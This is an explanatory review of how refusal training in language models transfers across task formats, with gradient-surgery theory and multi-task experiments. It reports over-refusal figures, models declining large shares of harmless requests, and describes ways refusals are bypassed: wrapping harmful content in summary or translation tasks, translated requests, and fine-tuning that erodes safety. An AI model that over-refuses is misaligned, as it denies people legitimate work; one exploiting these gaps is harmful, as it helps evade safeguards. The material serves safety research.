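# Transfer of refusal training across task formats in the fine-tuning of language models

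## Refusal training, task formats and what transfer means

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model example refusals, train it to prefer a refusal over a compliant answer, or reward it for refusing. In the public data for this training, the harmful requests are mostly questions and short instructions. People then use the trained models to summarize reports, translate letters, classify messages and extract names or figures from documents. A task format is the kind of job a prompt sets. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether refusals learned in one format appear in others.

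A user can ask a language model how to break into a secured building, in which case the model has to write the instructions itself. A user who already has a manual that lists tools and explains how to scout the site can paste it in and ask for a three-sentence summary, a French translation, or a list of every tool it mentions. A model trained to refuse the question may still carry out the other three tasks. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, gave such a manual to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and asked for the summary. The model wrote one, and declined only after the researchers had fine-tuned it on refusals to summarize other harmful documents.

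Summarizing, translating and extracting are content-transformation tasks, in which the model reworks a text supplied by the user. Transfer is a change in behaviour on one task caused by training on another, and it is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. If training on questions makes the model refuse to summarize the manual, the refusals have transferred. Whether the model should refuse, given that the user already has the text, is a separate dispute. The question of transfer arises again with new formats. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a model controls a robot.

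### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights so that some desired text becomes more probable. The loss measures how far the model still has to go. For a prompt x and a desired response y it is

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ),

where θ stands for the weights. The loss is zero if the model gives y a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. A fine-tuning step takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient ∇L (how a small change in each weight would change the loss) and moves the weights a little the other way:

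θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ),

with η setting the size of the step. Nothing here confines the effect to the prompts in the batch. The same weights produce refusals and summaries, so a step on one task can help another task or harm it, and it harms it when the two gradients conflict.

The order of the stages is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. This produces a base model, which continues text but answers requests unreliably. The next stage is instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses. The 7-billion-weight "Think" version used about 2.27 million of these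 prompts. They include the refusal training, with about 90,000 prompts, or 4%, coming from three safety collections.

Preference training comes next. The model is given two responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the preferred response is a refusal when the question is about making a bomb and an answer when it is about making a cake. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training favours those that score well. A customer may then fine-tune the finished model again, for example on a thousand translations that include no refusals.

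Models seem to learn most of their refusal behavior during supervised fine-tuning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench at each stage of training. The share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning of the "Instruct" version, rose during preference training, and ended at 3.9%.

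Ordinary training does not seem to produce refusals as a by-product, either. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo 3 on coding problems alone. Several habits of a chat assistant appeared anyway, such as presenting both sides of an issue, but refusals did not increase. Refusals dropped when they trained on a broad mix without the examples most associated with refusing, and came back when they added such examples to the coding data. The experiment was small, using a 1% sample of the data and training only a small set of added weights. Still, if refusal has to come from particular examples, the format of those examples could matter a good deal.

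### Why refusals come mostly as answers to questions

Instruction tuning covered many task formats with little effort because researchers already had datasets for summarization, translation, sentiment analysis and other standard tasks. Collections such as FLAN and T0 used templates to turn these datasets into prompts. Safety data consists of harmful prompts paired with refusals, which are mixed into the fine-tuning data. It grew out of worries about what a chatbot might tell people.

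Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 88 consist of chat-style questions and instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions and 9 of sentences to complete. Only 6 of the 144 contain examples of good conversations made for training. The reviewers were most interested in data that fits a chat, which may skew the count a little. But Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in training data. They write in *Multitask Mayhem* that the widely used refusal set they worked with covers only text generation, as do most others.

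Reusing prompts helps keep datasets in the question format. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 draw some or all of their prompts from older datasets. Of all 144 datasets in the review, 112 are only for evaluation, so a developer who trains on questions will probably test on questions too, and miss any gap in refusal between questions and other task formats.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, suggested that models process harmful documents because instruction tuning makes them useful in many formats, while refusal training concentrates on question answering. Comparing finished models cannot prove this hypothesis, but published recipes do show the imbalance. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a general mix of about 300,000 examples, including FLAN, from which the researchers deleted responses containing stock refusal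 phrases so that the model would not learn contradictory refusals. However many responses this removed, the remaining many-format part of the mix taught compliance almost exclusively. Of the 200,000 prompts in the Olmo 3 preference data, 19,660 come from FLAN and 11,881 from safety collections.

Not all of the safety data called "questions" here is simple. WildGuardMix, one of the Olmo 3 sources, includes both direct requests and adversarial ones that try to get around a model's refusals. *WildGuard* (2024) reports 86,759 items in the training set, including harmless prompts. Disguising a request is still different from supplying a document and asking for a summary of it.

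### Transfer, loss and language

A model may translate a harmful text because it never learned to refuse translations, or because it learned to and then lost that behavior. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 100 harmful examples brought back harmful outputs that OpenAI had trained away. Harmless data can have a similar effect, and *DataRx* (2026) cites evidence that the damage depends on how much the customer's task data differs from the safety data.

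We can only tell whether refusal never transferred to a task or was lost in later fine-tuning by measuring compliance before and after that fine-tuning. Jan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B. The released model carried out 29.4% of their harmful translation prompts, which rose to 100% after fine-tuning on ordinary computer code. The initial 29.4% may reflect refusal training that never transferred to translation, but the increase is refusal lost in the fine-tuning.

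Asking a harmful question in another language is also easily confused with asking for a translation. A user who asks a harmful question in Swahili instead of English still wants the model to answer a question. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) studied this case in *How I Aligned Your Model* and found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of the translated versions. In a translation task, the user asks the model to turn a harmful text from one language into another, and models often decline. The same researchers had to replace the harmful phrases in their prompts with placeholders before translating them, because a well-aligned model would probably have refused to translate the originals.

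Task and language can be varied separately. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize or translate 100 disturbing passages from Swiss criminal rulings, changing the language of the passage, output and instruction one at a time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage, rather than that of the output, multiplied the model's odds of refusing by about 2.6. A study that only compared English summaries with French translations could not separate the effect of task from that of language.

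### Two error rates

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model carries out. Papers also call it the attack success rate or, for document tasks, the task process rate. Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should have carried out, and its rate is the share of such requests that the model declines. Here are invented figures for three models, each with 100 harmful and 100 harmless documents to summarize:

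| Model | Harmful documents summarized | Harmless documents refused |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 95 | 1 |
| Model P | 5 | 90 |
| Model Q | 5 | 3 |

P and Q are equally good if only the first column is considered, even though P has merely stopped summarizing. The model with no refusal training has the best score in the second column alone.

Real models do behave like P. Fu and colleagues found that the older Llama-1-7B resisted harmful documents best when trained on 500 refusals, but it then also rejected about 80% of requests about ordinary news articles. GPT-OSS-20B complied with at most 0.5% of the harmful prompts in the main tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, but it also refused 32% to 45% of harmless prompts built on the same sentence patterns. The refusal rates for harmless prompts are probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

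A deeper problem in content-transformation tasks is that researchers disagree about which refusals to label as errors. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) count it as an error if a model will not translate the sentence "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. Such refusals would also hinder work like the 2025 experiments in *Translate, then Detect*, which use translation to help find toxic posts in many languages. By contrast, Fu and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, treat the processing of a harmful document as a sign of weak safety. The same refusal can therefore improve a model's score in one study and lower it in another.

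A model can also have a low harmful-compliance rate because it is unable to give usable answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked 200 small-model answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had marked as not harmful. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or produced nothing usable. The same caution applies to the 39.0% that Latif and colleagues measured for the Olmo 3 base model, because a base model often fails to give a usable answer to any kind of request.

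### What a clean test of transfer needs

Suppose format A is answering questions and format B is summarizing. An experimenter trains one copy of a model on refusals in format A only, a second copy on the same number of refusals in format B only, and a third on no refusals at all. The experimenter then asks all three to summarize the same harmful documents. If the first copy complies with 60% of the requests, the second with 10% and the third with 90%, then training on format A reduced compliance by 30 percentage points, which is 37.5% of the 80-point reduction from training on format B directly.

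That figure is evidence of transfer only if over-refusal did not change. If the copy trained on questions also refuses 30 percentage points more of the harmless documents, it has become more likely to refuse in general and has learned nothing specific to harmful summaries. The experimenter also has to measure over-refusal in format A, in case the training made the model refuse harmless questions too.

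The harmful content has to be the same in both formats, and many comparisons don't meet this requirement. Jan and colleagues based their text-generation prompts on Meta's usage policies and their code prompts on common malware, and drew on collections of hateful and biased statements for the rest of their test. A gap between tasks could therefore come from either the subject matter or the format. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023. They took questions that models refuse, forced answers out of two models with adversarial attacks, and used the 6,985 resulting texts as documents to summarize, translate or classify. The documents therefore contain what the refused questions asked for.

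Length is harder to keep constant, since a question may be ten words long while the harmful training documents in *Cross-Task Defense* average about 700 tokens. Length matters because models in the 2023 experiments blocked summaries of short documents more often than summaries of long ones. One remedy is to attach a question to the full document, so that the prompts for question answering and summarizing are equally long.

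The copies should differ only in their refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two styles of safety training in this way, using paired models with the same architecture, pre-training data, amount of safety training and other details of the training recipe. Finding a copy that has never been trained on refusals can be difficult. Rosser and Lee point out that Olmo 3 is trained on Tülu 3, an earlier instruction-tuning collection that includes safety prompts, before instruction tuning officially starts. Each prompt also needs several runs. Wuhrmann and colleagues ran every prompt three times and attributed 27% of the variation in their results to chance in sampling.

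*Cross-Task Defense* comes closest to this design. Fu and colleagues trained a model to refuse on one of five tasks, then tested it on the other four with harmful documents. They also tested it on harmless documents. All five tasks start from a text that the user supplies, so the experiment measures transfer only among document tasks. It does not test whether a model trained to refuse harmful questions will also refuse to summarize harmful documents, and training on public safety data relies on that transfer.

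## Theory: how a training step on one task changes another

For a single small training step on one task, calculus gives the sign and size of the change in another task's loss.

### The inner-product rule

Take two tasks, A and B, whose losses depend on the same weights θ, and write g_A and g_B for their gradients at the current weights. A fine-tuning step on task A moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_A. Expanding task B's loss around θ gives

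L_B(θ − ηg_A) = L_B(θ) − η g_A·g_B + terms in η² and higher powers.

The inner product g_A·g_B comes from multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If η is small enough, the later terms hardly matter, and

change in L_B ≈ −η g_A·g_B.

If the inner product is positive, the step on A also lowers B's loss, which is positive transfer. If it is zero, the step does not change B's loss. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises B's loss, which is interference. Setting B equal to A shows that the step lowers A's own loss by η|g_A|².

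The inner product also equals |g_A| |g_B| cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. Researchers often report only the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and leaves out the gradients' lengths. But the effect on refusals depends on those lengths too, so an ordinary task with a long gradient can weaken refusals a lot even if the cosine is only slightly negative.

The rule is symmetric. If a small step on refused questions lowers the loss on refused summaries, a step on refused summaries with the same η lowers the loss on refused questions by the same amount. When an experiment finds transfer in only one direction, the asymmetry must come from something outside a single small step, such as changes that build up over many steps.

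A model that refuses a harmful question but summarizes a harmful document may have refusal gradients for the two tasks that are at right angles, not opposed, so a training step on one has no first-order effect on the other. Directions picked at random in a space with billions of dimensions would be expected to be nearly at right angles. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this: a random step in n dimensions puts only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions. Real gradients are not random, as the paper stresses, but positive transfer still needs a cause, such as internal features that both formats use.

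Refusal loss can fall a lot without making refusals common. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 1%, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the model still complies almost every time.

### A conflict in two dimensions

In this invented example, a customer fine-tunes a model with only two weights on an ordinary task and mixes in some refused questions. At the current weights, the task has gradient g_T = (−4, 1) and the refused questions have gradient g_Q = (1, 1). Their inner product is −4 + 1 = −3, so the gradients conflict.

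The plain approach is to add the gradients, which gives (−3, 2), and step against the sum. The task loss then changes by −η(12 + 2) = −14η, and the refusal loss by −η(−3 + 2) = +η. Refusals get weaker even though the batch contains them, because their own gradient lowers the refusal loss by 2η while the task gradient, which is almost three times as long, raises it by 3η.

### PCGrad and one-sided projection

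Gradient surgery alters the gradients before the step. In the best-known version, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, do the following for each batch:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of every task separately.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks j in random order and take the inner product of g_i, as altered so far, with the original g_j.
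3. If it is zero or positive, leave g_i alone. If it is negative, remove the part of g_i that points against g_j: g_i ← g_i − (g_i·g_j / |g_j|²) g_j.
4. Add up the altered gradients and step against the sum.

Right after the projection, g_i is perpendicular to g_j, so by the inner-product rule a step along g_i no longer raises task j's loss. With three or more tasks, the order of the projections matters, because removing a conflict with one task can bring back a conflict with another. Choosing the order at random keeps these conflicts from always hurting the same task.

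In the example, PCGrad turns the task gradient into (−2.5, 2.5) and the refusal gradient into about (0.29, 1.18). The step against their sum lowers the task loss by 12.5η and the refusal loss by about 1.5η.

PCGrad treats both tasks alike, but a developer may care more about preserving refusals than about learning the customer's task quickly. The developer can instead leave the refusal gradient unchanged and project only the task gradient. The sum is then (−2.5, 2.5) + (1, 1) = (−1.5, 3.5). The refusal loss falls by 2η, as it would with the refusal gradient alone, while the task loss falls by 9.5η, compared with 14η under the plain sum. SafeGrad, a method for keeping refusals during fine-tuning, uses this one-sided projection.

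In *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*, Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024) developed a one-sided scheme that gives some tasks priority. They choose the protected task at random at each step, with higher odds for tasks that are doing badly. They warn that always protecting the same task would often favour it too much. A developer may want a fixed priority for refusals, but it slows learning whenever the gradients conflict.

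Does PCGrad still end up at a sensible place? Yu and colleagues prove that it does for two tasks, under three conditions. Both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the gradient of the total loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the step size is at most 1/L. PCGrad then converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The core of the proof is that each step with a conflict lowers the total loss by at least

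½η(1 − cos²φ)|g|²,

where g is the plain sum of the gradients. This is positive unless g is zero or the cosine is −1.

Stopping where the two gradients are exactly opposite is a flaw, because the total loss can still be above its minimum. With gradients (−4, 0) and (1, 0), the plain sum is (−3, 0) and training continues, but PCGrad projects each gradient to zero and stops. Yu and colleagues argue that gradients from small batches are too noisy to be exactly opposite. Progress can still be slow when they are nearly opposite, because at a cosine of −0.99 the factor (1 − cos²φ) is only 0.02. The losses of language models are not convex. For non-convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove the weaker result that PCGrad reaches a point where either the total gradient is nearly zero or the two gradients are opposite.

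Conflict alone does not justify gradient surgery, because the plain sum is still a correct direction for lowering the total loss. Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to conflict combined with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and curvature makes its task improve less, and the other task worsen more, than the first-order rule predicts. They prove that one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as a plain step when all three conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough. This guarantee covers only the total loss, which could fall while the refusal loss rises.

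### MGDA, CAGrad and Gradient Vaccine

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, searches for a step that helps every task. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to deep networks. At each step, it finds the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to one. If this average is not zero, stepping against it lowers every task's loss. If it is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order, and the algorithm stops. For two tasks, the weight on the first is (g_2 − g_1)·g_2 / |g_1 − g_2|², cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, the weights are 0.2 on the ordinary task and 0.8 on the refused questions. The average is (0, 1), and stepping against it lowers both losses by η. The shorter gradient gets most of the weight, so the model learns the ordinary task slowly.

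CAGrad (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*) stays closer to the average gradient, g_0. It chooses the update d that maximizes the smallest inner product g_i·d, subject to |d − g_0| ≤ c|g_0|, where the constant c limits how far d may stray from g_0. By the inner-product rule, this gives the task that gains least the largest gain the constraint allows. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows without limit it approaches MGDA. For c below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. MGDA and PCGrad lack this property, since they can stop at many different compromises between the tasks, and the developer cannot control which.

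Gradient Vaccine also acts on gradients that do not conflict. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, worked on translation between many languages, where related languages had more similar gradients. They argued that a cosine just above zero may be too low for a pair like French and Spanish, though PCGrad would leave it alone. Their method keeps a running average of the cosine for each pair of tasks and uses it as a target. When the current cosine φ is below the target φ*, the method adds to g_i this multiple of g_j:

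|g_i| (φ*√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − φ*²)) / (|g_j| √(1 − φ*²)).

The new gradient then has a cosine of exactly φ* with g_j. Setting φ* to zero gives PCGrad's projection. In principle, this method could bring unrelated gradients from two kinds of refusal closer together, if the running average of their cosine were above zero and the batch included both kinds.

### The case for and against the weighted sum

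A much simpler alternative to all of these methods is to multiply each task's loss by a fixed weight and add the results. The two approaches differ less than they seem to. In the example, projecting the task gradient adds 1.5 times the refusal gradient to it, so the one-sided step is g_T + 2.5g_Q. A developer who had given refusals a fixed weight of 2.5 would have taken the same step.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad in general amounts to weighting the losses, with the weights determined anew at each step, partly at random when there are more than two tasks. Unlike a fixed weighting, PCGrad adjusts the weights only when gradients conflict. A fixed weight of 2.5 would keep the extra emphasis on refusals even when there was no conflict to correct, and might well increase over-refusal.

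Kurin and colleagues also show that MGDA, and PCGrad with two tasks, can stop at any point where the plain sum would stop, and at other points too. They suggest that the benefits reported for surgery come partly from not fitting the training data fully, which techniques that need less computation can also achieve. PCGrad computes a gradient for each task at every step, while the plain sum needs only one. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues found in experiments that the specialized methods did no better than a weighted average.

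The main theoretical objection to a weighted sum is that it cannot reach every Pareto optimal compromise. A compromise is Pareto optimal if no other available model does better on one task without doing worse on another. Sener and Koltun argue that a weighted sum makes sense only when tasks do not compete, and that searching for good weights takes a lot of computation.

Suppose that only three models are available, again with invented numbers:

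| Model | Ordinary-task loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the task | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Specialist in refusing | 10 | 0 |

The two specialists and the balanced model are all Pareto optimal. With weights w and 1 − w, the specialists' weighted losses are 10(1 − w) and 10w, and the balanced model's is 6. One of the specialists always has a weighted loss of 5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. If the balanced model had a loss of 4 on each task, weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. In general, a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal compromise if the losses are convex or the set of achievable losses is convex. It misses compromises where the boundary of that set curves inward.

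In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) worked out how often such hollows occur in a small linear network with one shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its own best loss at the same time, so there is no trade-off and any positive weights will do. They note that this also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough.

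In narrower networks the tasks compete. The researchers solved two cases, a shared layer of width one and a layer one unit narrower than the number of tasks. For width one, the weighted sum reaches every compromise if, and under mild assumptions only if, flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, since flipping one sign is enough. It is rare with many tasks, because if the best predictions are random, the probability shrinks roughly exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. The compromises that the weighted sum misses tend to be the balanced ones.

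As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose picking at random between two trained models for each input. In the example above, picking each specialist with probability one half gives an average loss of 5 on each task, which is better than the balanced model. This seems a poor fit for refusals, because a user who is refused can ask again and may get the other model.

It is hard to say which case describes a large language model. It probably has enough capacity to refuse to summarise harmful documents and still summarise harmless ones, which would favour the weighted sum. Capacity does not help if the data contradict themselves, for example by pairing the same harmful document with a summary in one example and a refusal in another. Hu and colleagues point out that Xin and colleagues' theoretical explanation of their own experiments fails when the losses are not convex, and call for a new theory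 of why weighted sums do so well in modern networks. More importantly for transfer, all of this theory is about the losses in the training mix, so it does not cover a format that is missing from the mix.

### When the batch leaves out a format

We now add refused summaries to the two-dimensional example, with gradient g_S = (1, −1). The batch contains no refused summaries, so no method computes this gradient. It is perpendicular to the gradient of the refused questions, so training on one kind of refusal neither helps nor harms the other. The table shows how each update changes the three losses. In the last two columns, a plus sign means weaker refusals.

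| Method | Update vector | Ordinary task | Refused questions | Refused summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−3, 2) | −14η | +η | +5η |
| One-sided projection | (−1.5, 3.5) | −9.5η | −2η | +5η |
| PCGrad | (−2.21, 3.68) | −12.5η | −1.5η | +5.9η |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | −η | −η | +η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.86, 1.64) | −5.1η | −0.8η | +2.5η |

MGDA and CAGrad average the gradients instead of adding them, so their steps are shorter and only the signs and proportions can be compared with the other rows. Every method except the plain sum protects the refused questions, but none protects the refused summaries. One-sided projection leaves the damage to summaries at exactly 5η, the same as without surgery.

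One-sided projection adds a multiple k of the question-refusal gradient g_Q to the step, here k = 1.5. By the inner-product rule, this changes the summary-refusal loss by −ηk g_Q·g_S, where g_S is the summary-refusal gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the added term also lowers the summary-refusal loss. If they are perpendicular, it has no effect on that loss, and if they conflict, it raises it. Gradient surgery therefore protects refusal only on the tasks represented in the safety batch and on tasks to which that protection transfers.

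Gradient surgery can increase the damage over a whole training run. For each unit by which the task loss falls, the summary-refusal loss rises by 0.36 under the plain sum and by 0.53 under one-sided projection, because projection makes the task loss fall more slowly. If the gradients stayed the same, a customer who trained to a set task loss would weaken summary refusal more with surgery than without it.

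The obvious remedy is to add refused summaries to the batch. In this example, projecting the task gradient away from both kinds of refusal leaves nothing, because the two refusal directions are perpendicular and the space has only two dimensions. A real model has billions of weights, so some of the task gradient usually remains, but each additional format that a developer protects can still remove part of it.

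### Where the rule stops working

The first-order rule holds only for small steps. The next term in the expansion is ½η² g_A·(H_B g_A), where the matrix H_B describes the curvature of task B's loss. If this term is positive, it reduces or reverses any gain. Suppose the refusal loss in the example has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The one-sided step then lowers the loss by 2η − 7.25η², so the loss rises if η exceeds about 0.28. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and both gradients change along the way, so a measurement at the start is a poor predictor of the final effect.

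Noise makes the sign of the inner product unreliable. Each gradient comes from a small batch, and random variation tends to lengthen the vectors without aligning them, which pulls the cosine towards zero. Wang and colleagues found less similar gradients when they cut the batch from 500,000 tokens to 125,000. If training on one task has no real effect on the other, about half of all batches will still show a conflict by chance, and PCGrad will alter the gradients. Noise is especially a problem when a safety batch contains only a few refusals.

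Most language models are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Adam rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so its steps do not follow the gradient exactly. On the first step, this rescaling leaves little more than the signs, so the plain sum (−3, 2) and the one-sided result (−1.5, 3.5) both become (−1, 1). The two methods then take the same step, and to first order the loss on refused questions does not change.

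Adam also has momentum, so each update includes part of the earlier ones. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) points out that, because of momentum, the tasks' steps are not independent even when training alternates between tasks. The actual step can therefore harm refusals even when the projected gradient would not. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges with a simple form of momentum, but only for strongly convex losses.

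Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in a model that already refuses well, but the gradient inner-product rule fails to predict this. If training has brought the refusal loss to a minimum, its gradient is zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. The damage near such a minimum depends on curvature. Moving the weights by Δ raises the refusal loss by about ½ Δ·(FΔ), where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities react to changes in the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly concludes that the change in refusals depends on how sharp the most sensitive directions are and how far fine-tuning moves along them.

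Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can drift into these sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them, because the curvature of the customer's task bends the path. They prove that, if the model starts out exactly optimal at refusing and the task's curvature points towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved in those directions grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of time. Early in training, doubling the number of steps would multiply the damage by about 16. Their main experiments test other parts of the theory. A score for how far fine-tuning had moved in sensitive directions largely separated harmful from harmless datasets when they trained all the weights, but not when they trained only a small set of added ones.

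If this is right, a developer who identifies the sensitive directions once, before fine-tuning, and blocks only those will lose protection as training goes on. PCGrad and one-sided projection are less exposed because they recompute the gradients at every step. But both rely on the refusal gradient, which for a well-trained model is close to zero and mostly noise at the start. It becomes informative only after the refusals in the safety batch have begun to weaken.

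## Experiments on transfer and gradient surgery in ordinary multi-task learning

In theory, training on one task can help or harm another, and only experiments can show how often each happens. Most of these experiments are unrelated to safety. The best-known ones date from 2020 to 2022 and used models far weaker than today's.

### Transfer to unseen types of task

Instruction tuning gives the strongest evidence of positive transfer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a Google language model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets, sorted into 12 clusters by type of task. They called the result FLAN. To test the model on one cluster, such as translation, they trained a separate copy on the others. They left out whole clusters because, as Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* explains, training on one question-answering dataset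 might help with another, so leaving out a single dataset would not make the task new.

FLAN did better than the untuned model on 21 of 25 tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples. It also beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of the 25, though Wei and colleagues used the best of several prompt wordings for that comparison.

The translation scores suggest that the untuned model could already translate, and that training on other tasks mainly taught it to do so when asked. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues report that the untuned model scored 7.2 on French-to-English translation and FLAN scored 35.6, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with a human translation. But the untuned model reached 34.7 when the prompt included worked examples.

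FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Wei and colleagues point out that these tests involve finishing a text, which the model already does in pre-training, so instructions add little. That explains the lack of a gain, but not why accuracy on one of the tests, ReCoRD, fell so far, from 87.8% to 67.8%.

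To test how much the variety of training tasks matters, the researchers held out three task clusters: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from memory, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They then added training clusters one at a time, largest first.

| Clusters in training | Datasets | Average score on held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 11 | 49.9% |
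| + translation | 20 | 55.0% |
| + reading comprehension | 26 | 59.3% |
| + sentiment analysis | 30 | 59.2% |
| + turning data into text | 34 | 60.8% |
| + coreference | 37 | 61.9% |
| + a seventh cluster | 39 | 63.5% |

The score was still rising when Wei and colleagues added the last cluster. The sentiment analysis cluster added nothing, at least at that point in the sequence. The experiment can't show which cluster contributes most to which held-out task, as they acknowledge, because they added the clusters in only one order and each addition also brought more datasets.

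*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with T0, a model with 11 billion weights. The researchers held out four types of task at once: inference, coreference, sentence completion and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 beat the same model without the multi-task training on every held-out dataset, and matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11.

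They also varied the prompts and the number of training datasets. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that reversed a task, such as writing a question for a given answer, raised it on 9. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five datasets in that comparison, and increasing it to 55 raised the median on all five again. But the larger collections did not consistently make the model less sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

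That sensitivity can be large. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, T0 scored 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. Both cases required the same knowledge, so a change of format can hide an ability the model has.

The two projects disagree about whether instruction tuning helps small models with held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues found that it harmed performance in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues found gains in models with 11 billion and 3 billion weights. Their models had a different design and had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and their prompts were more varied. Any of these differences could be the cause, but capacity alone can't explain why a model with 3 billion weights improved while one with 8 billion got worse.

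### Which tasks help and which harm

FLAN and T0 show the effect of a whole mixture of tasks. An experimenter can test whether particular tasks help or harm each other by training a separate model on each task and comparing these with a model trained on several. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image models in *AutoScale*. Their benchmarks included Cityscapes (street scenes) and NYUv2 (indoor scenes). They trained the joint models with equal weights on the task losses, and also with the best of 20 other sets of weights.

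| Task | Trained alone | Joint, equal weights | Joint, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: label each pixel (higher is better) | 66.73 | 54.16 | 66.27 |
| Cityscapes: separate individual objects (error) | 10.55 | 9.96 | 10.36 |
| Cityscapes: disparity, a cue to distance (error) | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| NYUv2: label each pixel (higher is better) | 40.14 | 40.89 | 44.25 |
| NYUv2: depth (error) | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
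| NYUv2: angle of surfaces (error in degrees) | 24.10 | 27.26 | 24.42 |

With equal weights, joint training helped three of the six tasks and harmed the other three. Better weights removed nearly all the harm. Pixel labelling on Cityscapes lost more than 12 points with equal weights and less than half a point with the best ones. Picking the best of 20 runs inflates the results in the last column slightly, but is unlikely to account for a 12-point difference. Much of the interference seems to have come from the proportions of the mixture, and the tasks themselves seem to have been fairly compatible.

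This matters for research on task grouping, which tries to avoid interference by training together only tasks that conflict little. Which grouping looks right may depend on the set of weights used.

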